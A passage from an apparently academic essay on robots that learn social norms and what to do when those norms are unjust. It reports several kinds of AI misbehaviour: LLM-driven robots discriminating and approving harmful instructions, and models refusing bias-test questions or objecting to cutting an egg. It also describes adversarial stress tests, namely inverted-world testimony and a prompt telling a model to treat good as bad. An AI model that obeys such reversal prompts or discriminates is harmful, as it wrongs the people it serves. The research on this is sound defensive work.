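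If people's wishes adapt to injustice, their satisfaction is a poor measure of how just their situation is. Nussbaum, in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, therefore asks what people are actually able to do and to be, an approach that began with the economist Amartya Sen. Nussbaum argues that a life worthy of human dignity requires ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and play. A society that does not guarantee every citizen at least a threshold level of each one is not fully just, however rich it is. Nor may a government take one of these entitlements away from some people to increase total well-being, except perhaps in emergencies.

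The entry on affiliation bears most directly on the robot. It requires the social bases of self-respect and non-humiliation, and therefore protection from discrimination based on race, sex, sexual orientation, ethnicity, caste, religion or national origin. This clearly counts against refusing service to an ethnic group. It also gives a reason against "address the man first", though it is debatable whether a greeting can be humiliating. The list does not mention age.

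One objection to Nussbaum's list is that it tells women what they should want. Part of her answer is that the list guarantees opportunities without requiring anyone to use them. The Amish, for example, think it wrong to take part in politics but can still support the right to vote. Similarly, a robot that addresses whoever is nearer leaves a woman free to let her companion speak first. Nussbaum also treats people's actual wishes as secondary support for the list. The women in Andhra Pradesh were happy with the changes and would not have chosen to go back.

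Adaptive preferences remain difficult to tell from considered ones. Rosa Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, complains that Nussbaum never gives a clear account of the concept. Some philosophers also think adaptive preferences are less common than people suppose, since a woman who accepts a bad bargain may know it's bad but have no better option. But the designers don't have to work out which of the 14 women have adapted, because even if all 14 sincerely approve of the norm, they cannot give up the other 16 women's entitlement.

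Nussbaum's argument is about constitutional principles, so it needs some adjustment to apply to a robot's manners. She keeps the entries on her list abstract so that each society can fill in the details. A free speech law that suits Germany might be too restrictive in the United States, and a greeting that humiliates people in one country might be ordinary politeness in another. Nussbaum also separates justifying the list from enforcing it, and would allow military or economic sanctions against states only in very grave cases.

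### Human rights and custom

Human-rights law offers a standard that doesn't depend on accepting Nussbaum's philosophy. The United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948) begins by declaring all human beings free and equal in dignity and rights. Article 2 entitles everyone to the declaration's rights without distinction of any kind, such as race, sex or religion. Article 7 adds equality before the law and equal protection against discrimination. These articles do not mention custom, and applying a guarantee of equality before the law to a greeting in a lobby would be a stretch.

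The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW) in 1979. Article 5 obliges states to take all appropriate measures to modify social and cultural patterns of conduct, in order to eliminate prejudices and any customary or other practice based on the belief that one sex is inferior or superior to the other, or on stereotyped roles for men and women. Article 2 also requires states to act against discrimination by any person, organisation or enterprise, which would include a company that makes or uses robots.

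The convention defines discrimination as a distinction, exclusion or restriction based on sex that impairs women's equal enjoyment of their rights. A greeting may not have that effect. But Article 5 also covers customs based on the idea that one sex is inferior. If that is why men are greeted first in the building, the state has promised to work against the custom. Article 5 could also apply to "ladies first", if people say it because they think of women as delicate.

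The 1965 convention on racial discrimination comes closest to covering the despised visitors. It protects equal access to places and services intended for the general public, such as hotels and parks. It would apply only if the visitors are a racial or ethnic group, and a private office lobby may not count as such a place.

These treaties bind states, not robots or the companies that make them, and the phrase "appropriate measures" leaves governments a lot of discretion. The United States signed CEDAW but never ratified it. Nearly every other country has joined, and has thereby accepted, at least on paper, that a custom's popularity does not excuse it. If the occupants' own government has joined the treaty, they can't easily dismiss the designers' objection as personal taste, although some people regard human rights as a Western imposition.

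### Three versions of the limits

A designer who accepts one of these arguments still has to decide how much the limits should forbid. They could be thin, ruling out only the worst norms, or thicker. Three possible versions are:

- No serious harm: the robot won't follow a norm if doing so would seriously harm someone.
- No denial of equal access: the robot also won't give people worse service, or none, because of the group they belong to.
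- No expression of inferior status: the robot also won't treat people in a way that marks their group as inferior.

A ban on serious harm lets the robot greet the older visitor first and address the man first. Whether it lets the robot refuse service depends on what counts as harm. A visitor whom the robot turns away might lose an afternoon or might lose a job. The United Nations' *Joint general recommendation No. 31* (2019), by its committees on women's and children's rights, gives four criteria for a harmful practice:

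- It denies people's dignity or integrity and violates their human rights.
- It discriminates against women or children and has bad consequences for them, which may be physical, psychological, economic or social.
- Social norms that perpetuate male dominance and inequality keep it in place.
- Families, communities or society impose it, whether or not the victim consents.

The committees were mainly thinking of practices such as genital mutilation and child marriage. But excluding the despised visitors from a workplace could well be serious if economic and social harm count for them too, though it usually isn't if only physical injury counts. Whether one judges a single refusal or a policy also matters, because robots that refused a group all over a city could keep its members out of work.

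A ban on denying equal access rules out the refusal without anyone having to measure the harm. It still permits "address the man first" if the robot then helps both people together. But if the robot finishes with the man before turning to the woman, and issuing a badge takes three minutes, the norm denies her equal access because she waits three minutes longer on account of her sex.

This version can permit segregation. Suppose the occupants want the robot to send two ethnic groups to separate, equally comfortable waiting rooms, where everyone gets the same coffee and the same badge. The US Supreme Court accepted this kind of arrangement for railway carriages in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) but rejected it for schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), partly because separation made black children feel inferior. To rule out the waiting rooms, designers would have to treat the insult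 of being separated as a wrong in itself, even when everyone gets the same service.

Deborah Hellman's *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. Seating pupils by surname is harmless, but seating them by race demeans some of them because of what racial separation means in a society with a history of it. The intentions of whoever draws up the seating plan don't determine whether this is wrong. On this view, the limit on demeaning people is the same everywhere, but designers need local knowledge to apply it. If the women in this building say that addressing the man first signals that they matter less, the robot shouldn't do it.

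This version also covers cases that the thinner ones miss. Coggins and Steinert imagine staff who recommend a masculine voice for robots that give orders and a feminine one for robots that help people. Nobody suffers serious harm or gets worse service, but the voices suggest that men are better suited to lead.

| Limit | Greet the older visitor first | Address the man first | Refuse service to the despised group |
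|---|---|---|---|
| No serious harm | Permitted | Permitted | Depends on what counts as serious harm |
| No denial of equal access | Permitted | Permitted, unless women get slower service | Forbidden |
| No expression of inferior status | Permitted, unless it demeans the young | Forbidden if it ranks women below men | Forbidden |

### When rights conflict

Critics of rights-based limits object that rights often conflict, and so do not settle cases. Suppose a religious congregation asks its robot to direct men and women to separate halves of a prayer hall. Equality is a reason against this, while freedom of religion and freedom of association are reasons for it. The US Supreme Court has decided such conflicts in different ways. In *Roberts v. United States Jaycees* (1984), it let Minnesota require a large civic organisation to admit women as full members, but in *Boy Scouts of America v. Dale*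 (2000), it let the Scouts exclude a gay scoutmaster. The court's reasons for the difference, such as how selective a group is and what it stands for, cannot be derived from a bare list of rights.

Nussbaum replies that not every freedom deserves protection. Men have defended sexual harassment at work and sex with unwilling wives as liberties, and women cannot have equality unless men lose them. Nussbaum is also sceptical of giving cultural rights to groups, because every group contains a hierarchy and such rights often let its powerful members keep subordinating the others. This reply answers the office occupants well, since keeping other people's visitors out of a shared building is not a basic liberty. It works less well for the prayer hall, because freedom of religion and protection from discrimination are both on Nussbaum's list, and the list doesn't rank them.

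Defenders of limits can also point out that some cases are clear even though others are hard. Judges may disagree about scoutmasters, but this is no reason to doubt that a robot at a clinic should admit patients of every ethnicity. Article 12 of CEDAW similarly requires states to ensure women equal access to health care, and few believers would be unable to practise their faith if a clinic's robot admitted women.

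The objection has more force against thicker limits. A ban on serious harm will seldom interfere with religious practice, but a ban on expressing inferior status will do so more often, because many religions give men and women different roles, and members and outsiders may disagree about whether the difference implies a ranking. In the prayer hall, designers could reasonably require only equal access. The robot could then direct men and women to separate halves, as long as both halves are equally good and worshippers are free to ignore the directions. This is easier to justify than the separate waiting rooms, because the worshippers joined a congregation that prays this way, while the visitors only came for an appointment.

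All three versions rule out norms that make a robot withhold something people badly need, such as medical treatment, because of the group they belong to. They differ on norms that rank or separate people without depriving them of anything important. "Address the man first" is usually a norm of this kind, so a designer who wants to override it must hold that expressing contempt or inferiority can be wrong even when it has no further consequences. That claim is more controversial than a ban on serious harm, but acting on it would burden the men in the building very little, since they would get the same service whether or not the robot spoke to them first.

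## How moral limits are built into a robot that learns norms

After designers choose an ethical limit, they have to make it hold in a robot that keeps learning from people who may disagree with it. The computer scientist Taylor Olson has worked on this problem for several years, mostly with Kenneth Forbus, his doctoral adviser at Northwestern University. In *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, Olson (2022) argues that a robot that learns norms purely from data will be ethical only if the data happen to be. His example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users. Within 15 hours, Tay had called feminism a "cult" and also posted that it loved feminism. Microsoft took it down on the day of its release.

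Designers could filter the data, but Olson (2025), in his dissertation *A Formal Theory of Norms*, doubts that they could catch everything. He also thinks that if the chatbot Tay had met only decent people, it would have been decent by luck. He borrows an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which Gullible Joe believes whatever his friends tell him. As a joke, they tell him that the moon is made of cheese, and it turns out that it is. Joe's belief is true, but it isn't knowledge, because he would have believed his friends whatever they said. A robot that learned "do not harm people" from its teachers is like Joe if other teachers could just as easily have taught it the opposite.

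This argument assumes that some moral norms are true regardless of what anyone believes, which Harman and Wong would dispute. But designers can worry about Tay without settling that dispute, as long as they want the robot to avoid certain conduct and see that its teachers could persuade it to act that way.

### Two questions about a norm

Olson wants a robot to separate what a population thinks should be done from what the robot itself thinks should be done. It can learn the first from testimony. The reception robot can correctly record that most occupants want it to address the man first, and use this to predict that they will be surprised if it doesn't, without adopting the norm.

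To answer for itself, the robot needs a justification. Olson defines the norm grounding problem as the task of finding one that leads from a norm the robot has only picked up from other people to a moral first principle, or to another norm that it has already justified in this way. In the dissertation the justification is a logical proof. Given a moral axiom M and background knowledge B, the robot has to show that the norm N follows from them:

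{M} ∪ B ⊢ N

The norm "driving drunk is impermissible" follows from the axiom "harming is impermissible" and the fact that driving drunk causes harm. Olson calls a norm that can be proved this way normative knowledge, and a norm that rests on testimony alone normative belief. Most conventions, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, have no proof, so a robot can only learn them from people.

A robot can check a factual claim with its sensors, but no sensor detects wrongness, so it can only justify a norm by proving it from a more basic norm. These proofs have to start somewhere, and Olson starts them from a few very general axioms that he hopes everyone accepts.

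### From testimony to belief

Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, turned this proposal into a working system. It stores each norm in a norm frame with slots for behaviour, context, evaluation and prevalence, though the system ignores prevalence. The evaluation is obligatory, optional or impermissible. For "don't smoke in the house", the behaviour is smoking, the context is being in a home and the evaluation is impermissible. Unlike a norm frame, Malle's tuple also records how strongly people demand an action. But the frame expresses behaviours and contexts in formal logic, so the system can derive one norm from another.

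Olson and Forbus combine conflicting testimony using Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence that can represent ignorance explicitly. Each piece of testimony distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of possible evaluations. Mass on the full set means that the testimony leaves the question open.

Olson and Forbus (2024), in *Normative Testimony and Belief Functions*, illustrate this with a visit to the Flarps, an imaginary island society. Your friend Mary whispers that you don't have to wear shoes in public. Later Demarcus, a barista whose boss has just scolded him, yells at a customer to put shoes on. Mary left open whether shoes are optional or forbidden, so her testimony assigns 0.9 to the set {optional, impermissible} and 0.1 to the full set. Demarcus was under pressure, so his testimony assigns only 0.3 to {obligatory} and 0.7 to the full set.

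Dempster's rule multiplies the masses for every pair of sets, assigns each product to the overlap between the two sets, and rescales the result to make up for pairs that contradict each other:

m(C) = Σ m₁(A) m₂(B) / (1 − K), summed over all A and B whose overlap is C

K is the total product for contradictory pairs, here 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The combined masses are:

- Shoes are not required: 0.63 / 0.73 ≈ 0.86
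- Shoes are required: 0.03 / 0.73 ≈ 0.04
- Undecided: 0.07 / 0.73 ≈ 0.10

The belief in a claim is the mass that directly supports it, and its plausibility is all the mass compatible with it. The system accepts a claim if the average of the two is at least 0.9. For "not required", belief is 0.86 and plausibility is 0.96. Their average is 0.91, so the system accepts that the Flarps do not require shoes.

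The reliability figures are the weakest part of this approach. Olson and Forbus suggest that a listener should ask how often, in the speaker's position, it would say what it believes, but they admit that a robot has no such experience to draw on.

The method also gives majorities a lot of power. Suppose each of the 100 occupants in the reception case has a reliability of 0.9, the figure Olson used in the dissertation's experiments, and that the 80 say the robot must address the man first while the other 20 say it need not. The combined belief that it must is practically 1. Even a split of 51 to 49 would give about 0.99, because opposing answers cancel out and leave two on the majority's side. This makes sense for 100 independent measurements of one temperature, but not for 100 colleagues who may disagree. Olson and Forbus require that no speaker's opinion vanish completely, and formally none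 does, but the 49 dissenters' view keeps a mass of only about 0.01.

Olson and Forbus designed the 2024 method to describe what a population believes, even if that population is immoral. They warn against using it to guide an AI system's actions without explicit moral guardrails.

### How an axiom blocks a norm

The 2023 system has five axioms. Four prohibit harming an agent, hindering freedom, unfairness and hindering access to resources, and the fifth is an obligation to help. The 2025 version adds prohibitions on lying and breaking agreements. Each axiom is a norm frame that testimony cannot change.

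Suppose everyone tells the robot that kicking dogs is good. The system then reasons as follows:

1. It sets up a hypothetical situation in which someone kicks a dog.
2. Its background knowledge includes the facts that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent is a way of harming one.
3. So kicking a dog implies harming an agent, which an axiom forbids.
4. By a rule of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, anything that implies a forbidden act is also forbidden. So kicking a dog is impermissible.
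5. If the system can prove an evaluation in this way, it adopts it. Otherwise it adopts the community's.

The testimony remains on record as an answer to the question about the population, but no amount of it changes what the robot adopts.

The 2024 method leaves out the rule in step 4 when inferring what other people believe, because a population may believe that harming people is wrong and that war harms people, yet not believe that war is wrong.

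### The inverted world

Olson and Forbus tested the system with a questionnaire from research on moral development. The psychologists Lawrence Kohlberg and Elliot Turiel studied how people come to distinguish moral rules from conventions. Turiel and others argued that even young children can tell them apart. Typically, a child who is told that the teacher allows both will accept eating with one's fingers but still say that hitting someone is wrong.

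Olson and Forbus collected 133 descriptions of transgressions from earlier studies. Of these, 109 were distinct, with 34 moral and 75 conventional. They reversed all the evaluations to create an "Inverted World", in which everyone says that people should hit each other, talk back to teachers and eat with their fingers. They trained the system on this testimony with and without the axioms, and asked it which acts were permissible.

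The system got all 34 moral cases wrong without axioms and 28 right (82%) with them, giving the expected reason in 26 of those 28. It learned all 75 inverted conventions without axioms and still learned 74 with them, missing only talking back to a teacher, which it classified as harm. When Olson and Forbus trained it on the normal testimony instead, both versions got all 109 cases right. The dissertation reports the same scores for the later system.

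The score of zero was inevitable, since a system that only copies testimony will copy false testimony. The 28 correct answers depended heavily on preparation. Where earlier studies disagreed about whether a case was moral, Olson and Forbus chose the label that fitted their axioms, and they added missing concepts by hand. For the 2025 version, Olson wrote 120 extra facts and 20 extra rules. The experiment shows that a system with axioms can resist hostile testimony when someone has supplied the relevant knowledge, but it doesn't show how the system would handle cases its designers had not prepared for.

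The system got all 27 cases that depended on a prohibition right, but only one of the seven that depended on the obligation to help. A ban on harm covers every specific way of harming someone, but a duty to help doesn't imply a duty to give any particular kind of help, so the system couldn't reject "you should not help someone that is injured". The occupants' norm about the despised visitor could get through in the same way if they described it as a rule about whom not to help. To block it, designers would have to classify the refusal as something forbidden, such as unfair treatment.

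### The reception robot's verdict

The system records the norm "address the man first" in a frame, with a man and a woman arriving together as the context and "obligatory" as the evaluation. It easily infers from the survey that the occupants hold this norm. It then searches for a proof that following the norm would break an axiom.

To complete the proof, the robot needs background knowledge that connects being addressed second with harm or unfairness. Without it, the robot's axioms against harm and unfairness don't apply, so it addresses the man first.

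A designer could add a connection by writing another rule. One of Olson's handwritten rules makes it discriminatory to banish someone because the person is disabled, and a similar rule could make it unfair to address someone second because she is a woman. The proof would then succeed, and the robot wouldn't adopt the norm even if all 100 occupants endorsed it. If the designer wrote the rule for both sexes, the robot wouldn't adopt "ladies first" either.

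The other two norms also depend on what the designer adds:

| Rule added to the background knowledge | Greet the older visitor first | Address the man first | Refuse service to the despised group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Adopted | Adopted | Adopted, unless a badge counts as a necessary resource |
| Putting someone second because of their sex is unfair | Adopted | Blocked | As above |
| Turning someone away because of their group is unfair | Adopted | Adopted | Blocked |
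| Ranking or excluding people by any trait they did not choose is unfair | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The last rule is the easiest to write and blocks both norms that seem unjust, but it also blocks a harmless courtesy. None of these choices changes an axiom, so the designers could all agree that unfairness is wrong and still build robots that behave differently in the lobby.

### From a verdict to an action

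A robot also has to use its verdicts when it plans. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, make permissibility a precondition of a plan, so the system drops any plan it can't show to be permissible. Their program SocialBot applies this to privacy. If Karli says "You may share my medical records" and also "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking", the logic treats the narrower prohibition as an exception, whichever she said first. Unlike the calculus in their earlier paper, *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024), the planning system also needs a default for cases nobody has mentioned. SocialBot keeps information private by default, but Olson and colleagues suggest permitting ordinary acts such as walking.

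SocialBot answered correctly in all 1,536 test dialogues. The researchers generated these dialogues to cover every type of conflict between norms, but they tested only one kind of action, sharing someone's preferences. SocialBot also consults only one person's norms at a time. That works for medical records, since they belong to Karli, but a greeting involves at least two visitors, and the occupants also have views about it.

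Olson and colleagues describe norms in this system as guard rails rather than motivators. A guard rail could stop the robot from telling the despised visitor to leave, but it would not make the robot issue a badge, so the visitor would still be stuck in the lobby if the robot did nothing.

### Where people draw the moral line

The inverted-world test depends on a line between morality and convention that people in different cultures may draw in different places. In *Affect, Culture, and Morality* (1993), Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias told 360 adults and children in Brazil and the United States about offensive acts that hurt nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Students at elite universities mostly saw these acts as matters of convention or personal preference, but most other participants, especially in Brazil, saw them as moral violations.

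In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007), Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues questioned whether people always treat harm as a moral matter, so that custom and authority can't make it acceptable. Their respondents were much more willing to accept an officer whipping a sailor 300 years ago, when whipping was common on ships, than today. Paulo Sousa disputed their interpretation of this result in 2009, in the article from which Olson takes the questionnaire.

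Olson and Forbus can reply that they are saying where the moral line should be, not where people draw it. "Some acts are wrong, full stop", they write, and a survey showing that people accept whipping would not make it right. This is a fair reply, but it means they can't use the psychology to support their axioms, because if Brazilian participants can be wrong about the flag, Turiel's children can be wrong too.

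Olson and Forbus also give an example that shows how much the axioms leave open. Some Brahmans hold that eating chicken after a funeral is morally wrong because it harms a soul in the afterlife, and Olson and Forbus want their system to disagree. These Brahmans accept that harm is wrong but disagree with Olson and Forbus about what can be harmed. Anyone who builds a knowledge base that counts dogs as agents and leaves out the souls of the dead has already taken a side on that question.

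### The encoders' say-so

Olson himself raises a more basic objection. A robot that follows its teachers accepts norms because the teachers say so, and a robot with axioms seems to accept them because its programmers say so. In 2022 he compared this to the view that things are right because God commands them, with the programmers in the role of God. He answers that the axioms should be abstract enough to depend little on any one society's outlook. The dissertation adds that the programmers should choose them as if behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance, not knowing their own place in society. Olson concludes that he may have fended off the objection but is not sure he has resolved it.

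Abstract principles are easier to agree on, since hardly anyone defends harm or unfairness as such, but the disputed decision in the reception case is in a concrete rule about greetings. The 120 facts and 20 rules leave a lot of room for a programmer's opinions. The choice of axioms isn't neutral either. In 2022, Olson mentioned one possible starting point, Moral Foundations Theory, which lists care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The later axioms include harm, fairness and freedom but omit authority and sanctity, from which a traditional community might try to derive "the man comes first".

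A better defence is that every design imposes some of its designers' decisions on other people. Designers who make a robot follow the majority have decided for everyone that the majority should win. People can at least read axioms and rules and object to a particular line. This doesn't give the programmers any authority to write them, but it makes their decisions easier to challenge.

Olson also accepts that the axioms are too strict. A ban on harm, for example, would forbid a surgeon from cutting into a patient. He suggests that the system might instead produce reasons for and against an action and leave the final judgment to a person, though this would be impractical for a robot receptionist if it had to consult someone before every greeting.

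### Robots run by language models

Many newer robots plan with large language models, which have no separate store of norms for an axiom to check. They can also discriminate without a community teaching them to. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested several leading models of the time on tasks such as choosing a facial expression, keeping a suitable distance from people and helping at home. The models labelled people untrustworthy when they were described as "gypsy" or "mute", but not when they were described as "European" or "able-bodied". They also approved harmful instructions, including taking away people's mobility aids, and every model failed the tests.

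Those models are now obsolete, but the problem remains. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) found bias in a robot's choice of route when the request included personal details such as age and ethnicity. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that proprietary models now refuse so many of the questions in popular bias tests that the tests have become unreliable. The researchers instead gave models a picture of the user and an unrelated task, such as writing a story or explaining a term, and compared the results across demographic groups. Proprietary models showed less bias than open ones, but still some. A reception robot might therefore decline to say which visitors look trustworthy but still treat visitors from different demographic groups differently.

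### Written constitutions

A constitution is the closest thing such robots have to an axiom. It is a list of rules in ordinary language that designers put at the start of the model's prompt. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, used a model to write the rules. Their system edited hazards into photographs of homes and offices, described what could go wrong and drafted rules to prevent it. It then merged the rules, looked for situations in which they would give bad results, and amended them.

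The researchers at Google DeepMind tested the constitutions on their ASIMOV benchmark, which asks whether a robot should carry out an instruction and compares the answers with human judgments. They also ran a reversed condition, in which the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but to obey its constitution strictly. The results for Gemini 1.5 Pro included:

| Constitution | Ordinary condition | Reversed condition | Average |
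|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Best generated version, 128 rules | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In the ordinary condition, the best constitution improved on having none by only about four percentage points. Most of the average gain came from the reversed condition, where the model without a constitution had no other rules to rely on. That condition resembles Olson's inverted world, but the prompt included an instruction to keep to the rules, so the result doesn't show whether people could persuade the model to abandon them. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a companion project based on science fiction, reports a larger gain, from 79.4% to 95.8%.

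Specific rules held up better than general ones. A short constitution that appealed to what a good person would do scored 88.8% in the ordinary condition but 61.3% in the reversed one, because the model's idea of a good person had been reversed too. A rule against leaving a fenced area doesn't depend on that idea. This is a problem for Olson's hope that very abstract principles will be the safest, since someone or something still has to interpret them.

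The generated rules leave the reception case open. One requires the robot to communicate respectfully and politely but, like Malle's hard-coded norm of politeness, leaves the occupants to define politeness. The benchmark has a similar weakness, because it counts an answer as correct if it matches the preferred human label. A high score shows that a model's answers match the judgments of the raters, who could share a prejudice.

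Sermanet and colleagues also intend their rules to be revisable. In one demonstration, the model objected to cutting an egg because its constitution included a rule against harming living things. The researchers point out that people disagree about this, and conclude that humans should amend constitutions to fit each group's cultural values. They reject a single universal constitution for the same reason. Local amendment would let a vegetarian household keep the rule about eggs, but it could also let the occupants add a rule against serving the despised group. A constitution therefore works as an ethical limit only if some of its rules can't be amended locally.

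Later work has focused on physical danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which covers injuries, the physical limits of a robot's body and hazards in video. According to *ARC* (2026), every major model tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had a constraint violation rate of at least 30% when it had to reason about physics, images and its own body together. Google DeepMind added another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. *LEASH* (2026), which combines a shared written safety policy with safety gates, made robots safer with all six foundation models it tested, without reducing their success at tasks.

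These safeguards can miss discrimination. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes policies against hate speech by the robot and tests of its actions that focus on injury. A robot that politely told the despised visitor it could not issue a badge might satisfy both, because it would not have insulted or injured anyone.

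## Refusing, staying neutral or working against an unjust norm

An ethical limit can stop a robot from mistreating someone, but the robot still has to respond to that person in some way. Some philosophers and roboticists therefore want robots to behave justly, not just avoid the worst treatment. Lena Fiedler argues in *What's appropriate?!* that if a society systematically oppresses its minorities, many of its widely accepted norms will be oppressive too, so robots should not simply mirror them.

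Fiedler, a doctoral researcher at the Berlin Ethics Lab, rejects two obvious solutions. The first is to give a robot one fixed set of manners, such as addressing everyone in German as "sir or madam", but those would still be some group's manners, even if members of the public helped choose them. The second is to have the robot adapt to each person, but it might then speak German to elderly women and English to people of colour, which could be racist even if the designers meant well.

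Fiedler first made this argument at a 2024 conference and found its conclusion unsatisfying, because it left open what makes a norm just. The later essay adds some guidance, including that robots should not analyse personal data to treat individuals differently. A robot that never sorts visitors by sex cannot put men first. But Fiedler also wants robots to help people with their particular needs, and a robot receptionist can't direct a wheelchair user to the lift without noticing the wheelchair.

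Fiedler also recommends a framework by Zhu, Wen and Williams (2024), in *Robots for Social Justice (R4SJ)*. It asks researchers to:

- name the community they want to benefit;
- name which of Nussbaum's capabilities they want to enhance;
- show, by listening to the community, that its members value those capabilities;
- identify the social conditions that shape what they value;
- map who has power within the community, and between it, the engineers and everyone else involved.

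Zhu and colleagues reviewed 521 papers from a leading conference on human–robot interaction. Only 99 specified a group of users, and 90 clearly considered that group's needs. Low-income communities and communities of colour were absent.

Zhu and colleagues start from communities that social structures put at a disadvantage, so their approach isn't simply deference, even though engineers are supposed to follow the community's priorities. They point out that engineers must say whose capabilities they are enhancing, because a robot could also enhance a capability of organised white supremacists by strengthening their social ties. In the office building, this approach would direct attention to the despised visitors and the 30 women. It doesn't fully answer Fiedler's question, though. *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human--computer interaction* (2026) notes that the framework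 aims at an equitable distribution of opportunities and resources but does not specify what would make it equitable.

### Mirroring a prejudice or challenging it

Designers sometimes say that they only reflect society's prejudices, so blaming them would be like blaming a mirror for what it reflects. Fossa and Sucameli (2022), in *Gender Bias and Conversational Agents*, imagine a company where white men aged 55 to 65 hold 80% of the senior posts, and where surveys show that men of that age associate secretarial work with women. A robot secretary with a feminine appearance would fit these men's expectations, and by this reasoning its designers would not be to blame.

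Fossa and Sucameli reply that robots that reflect people's expectations also change people. If people apply their expectations of women to robots, they may also apply habits they form with robots to women. The executives would practise treating a feminine figure as a subordinate every day, which could make them less likely to promote women. Designers would be responsible for helping to normalise the prejudice, even though they did not create it. This feedback hypothesis is plausible, but Fossa acknowledges in *Social Robotics as Moral Education?* (2022) that researchers disagree about it.

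Fossa and Sucameli compare four policies: exploiting gender stereotypes, removing all gender cues, using only cues that do not reinforce discrimination, and using cues to fight it. They reject the first and doubt that the second is achievable, since people readily attribute gender to things that talk. They prefer the third. The fourth would include giving the robot secretary a masculine appearance to make the executives notice their assumptions. They sympathise with this approach but worry about manipulation, and Fossa's own paper also ends by advising caution. Fiedler is bolder and encourages engineers to build robots that defy established norms, including "queer robots" and "counter-stereotypical robots".

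### Taking part and tolerating

The mirror defence fails even if robots have no effect on anyone's attitudes, because a robot that carries out an unjust norm directly helps to wrong people. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that people are complicit when they knowingly contribute to a wrong that someone else commits, even if they don't share the wrongdoer's aims. How much blame they deserve depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible they are for contributing, how much their contribution matters and how far they share the purpose behind the wrong. Someone who merely tolerates a wrong may contribute nothing to it, in which case they may still deserve criticism, but not for complicity.

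A robot probably can't be blamed, so the people who might be complicit are those who supply and operate it. Suppose the occupants decide to exclude the despised group and the robot controls the badges. The robot then keeps the visitor out, and a supplier who has read the survey can't claim ignorance. Finding the policy repugnant would reduce the supplier's blame but not remove it. If the same supplier's robot only watered the plants while a human guard turned visitors away, the supplier would be tolerating the policy without taking part in it. A robot that follows the norm "address the man first" contributes just as directly as the one that controls the badges, but to a much smaller wrong.

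If the supplier refuses, a competitor may sell the occupants a compliant robot anyway, and the visitor still won't get a badge. But if that excused the supplier for selling one, it would excuse every competitor too, and none of them would be to blame for leaving the visitor in the lobby.

Lepora and Goodin think complicity is sometimes acceptable overall. They discuss aid agencies in the camps for Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide, where perpetrators were in control and lived off the aid. An agency could reasonably stay if leaving meant abandoning the other refugees. A supplier might similarly leave a robot with sexist manners in a clinic if patients would otherwise have no way to call a nurse. This reasoning can't justify refusing to serve the visitor, who gets nothing from the compromise.

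### What the robot could do instead

Between obeying a norm and campaigning against it, designers have several options with different costs:

| Option | Cost to the people the norm wrongs | Cost to other users | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | The full wrong, every time | Those who dislike the norm see it confirmed | Complicity, and legal risk where the law forbids discrimination |
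| Redesign the task so that the norm does not arise | Little, if the new routine treats them equally | Some lose a privilege | Design work and a few complaints |
| Decline silently | They may not know what happened or where to get help | They can't tell a refusal from a fault | Lost trust when people find out |
| Decline and explain | They may have to listen to a dispute about themselves | Embarrassment for whoever gave the instruction | Friction with customers |
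| Oppose the norm openly | Unwanted attention, perhaps retaliation | Pressure on their opinions | Customers may reject the robot |
| Do not deploy the robot | They lose its help and deal with people who may hold the norm | They lose its help too | A lost sale or an idle machine |

Redesign works well for the greeting. The robot can say "Good morning, welcome to you both" and then help whoever is nearer, without anyone having to discuss sexism.

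A norm of refusing service leaves no such middle way, since the robot either gives the visitor a badge or doesn't. Designers can still make the norm harder to apply, for example by having the robot call the host for every visitor without recording anyone's ethnicity. But if an occupant then tells it to send a particular person away, the robot has to obey or refuse.

It is unclear what staying neutral would mean at that point. A robot that disregards the instruction and issues the badge has taken the visitor's side, but if it does nothing for either person, the occupant gets what they wanted. Azeem and colleagues point out that even a robot that treats everyone alike may be unfair in a place where only some groups are welcome. If a guard at the street door already turns the despised group away, equal treatment at the reception desk won't help them.

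Briggs, Williams and colleagues, in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (2021), advise against having a robot say "certainly" and then not carry out the instruction, because this deceives people and they may stop trusting the robot when they find out. Saying "certainly" could also suggest to anyone listening that the instruction was acceptable.

Azeem and colleagues want results like theirs to help people decide when not to use language models. Withholding a robot ends the supplier's contribution to the wrong, but visitors may then meet a human receptionist who enforces the same norm more eagerly. Withholding therefore makes most sense when the customer insists on the discriminatory function. If the customer would accept a fair robot, supplying one helps the visitors more.

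The case for redesigning the task or withholding the robot is based only on argument. The experiments study what robots say when they refuse or object.

### How people react to a refusal

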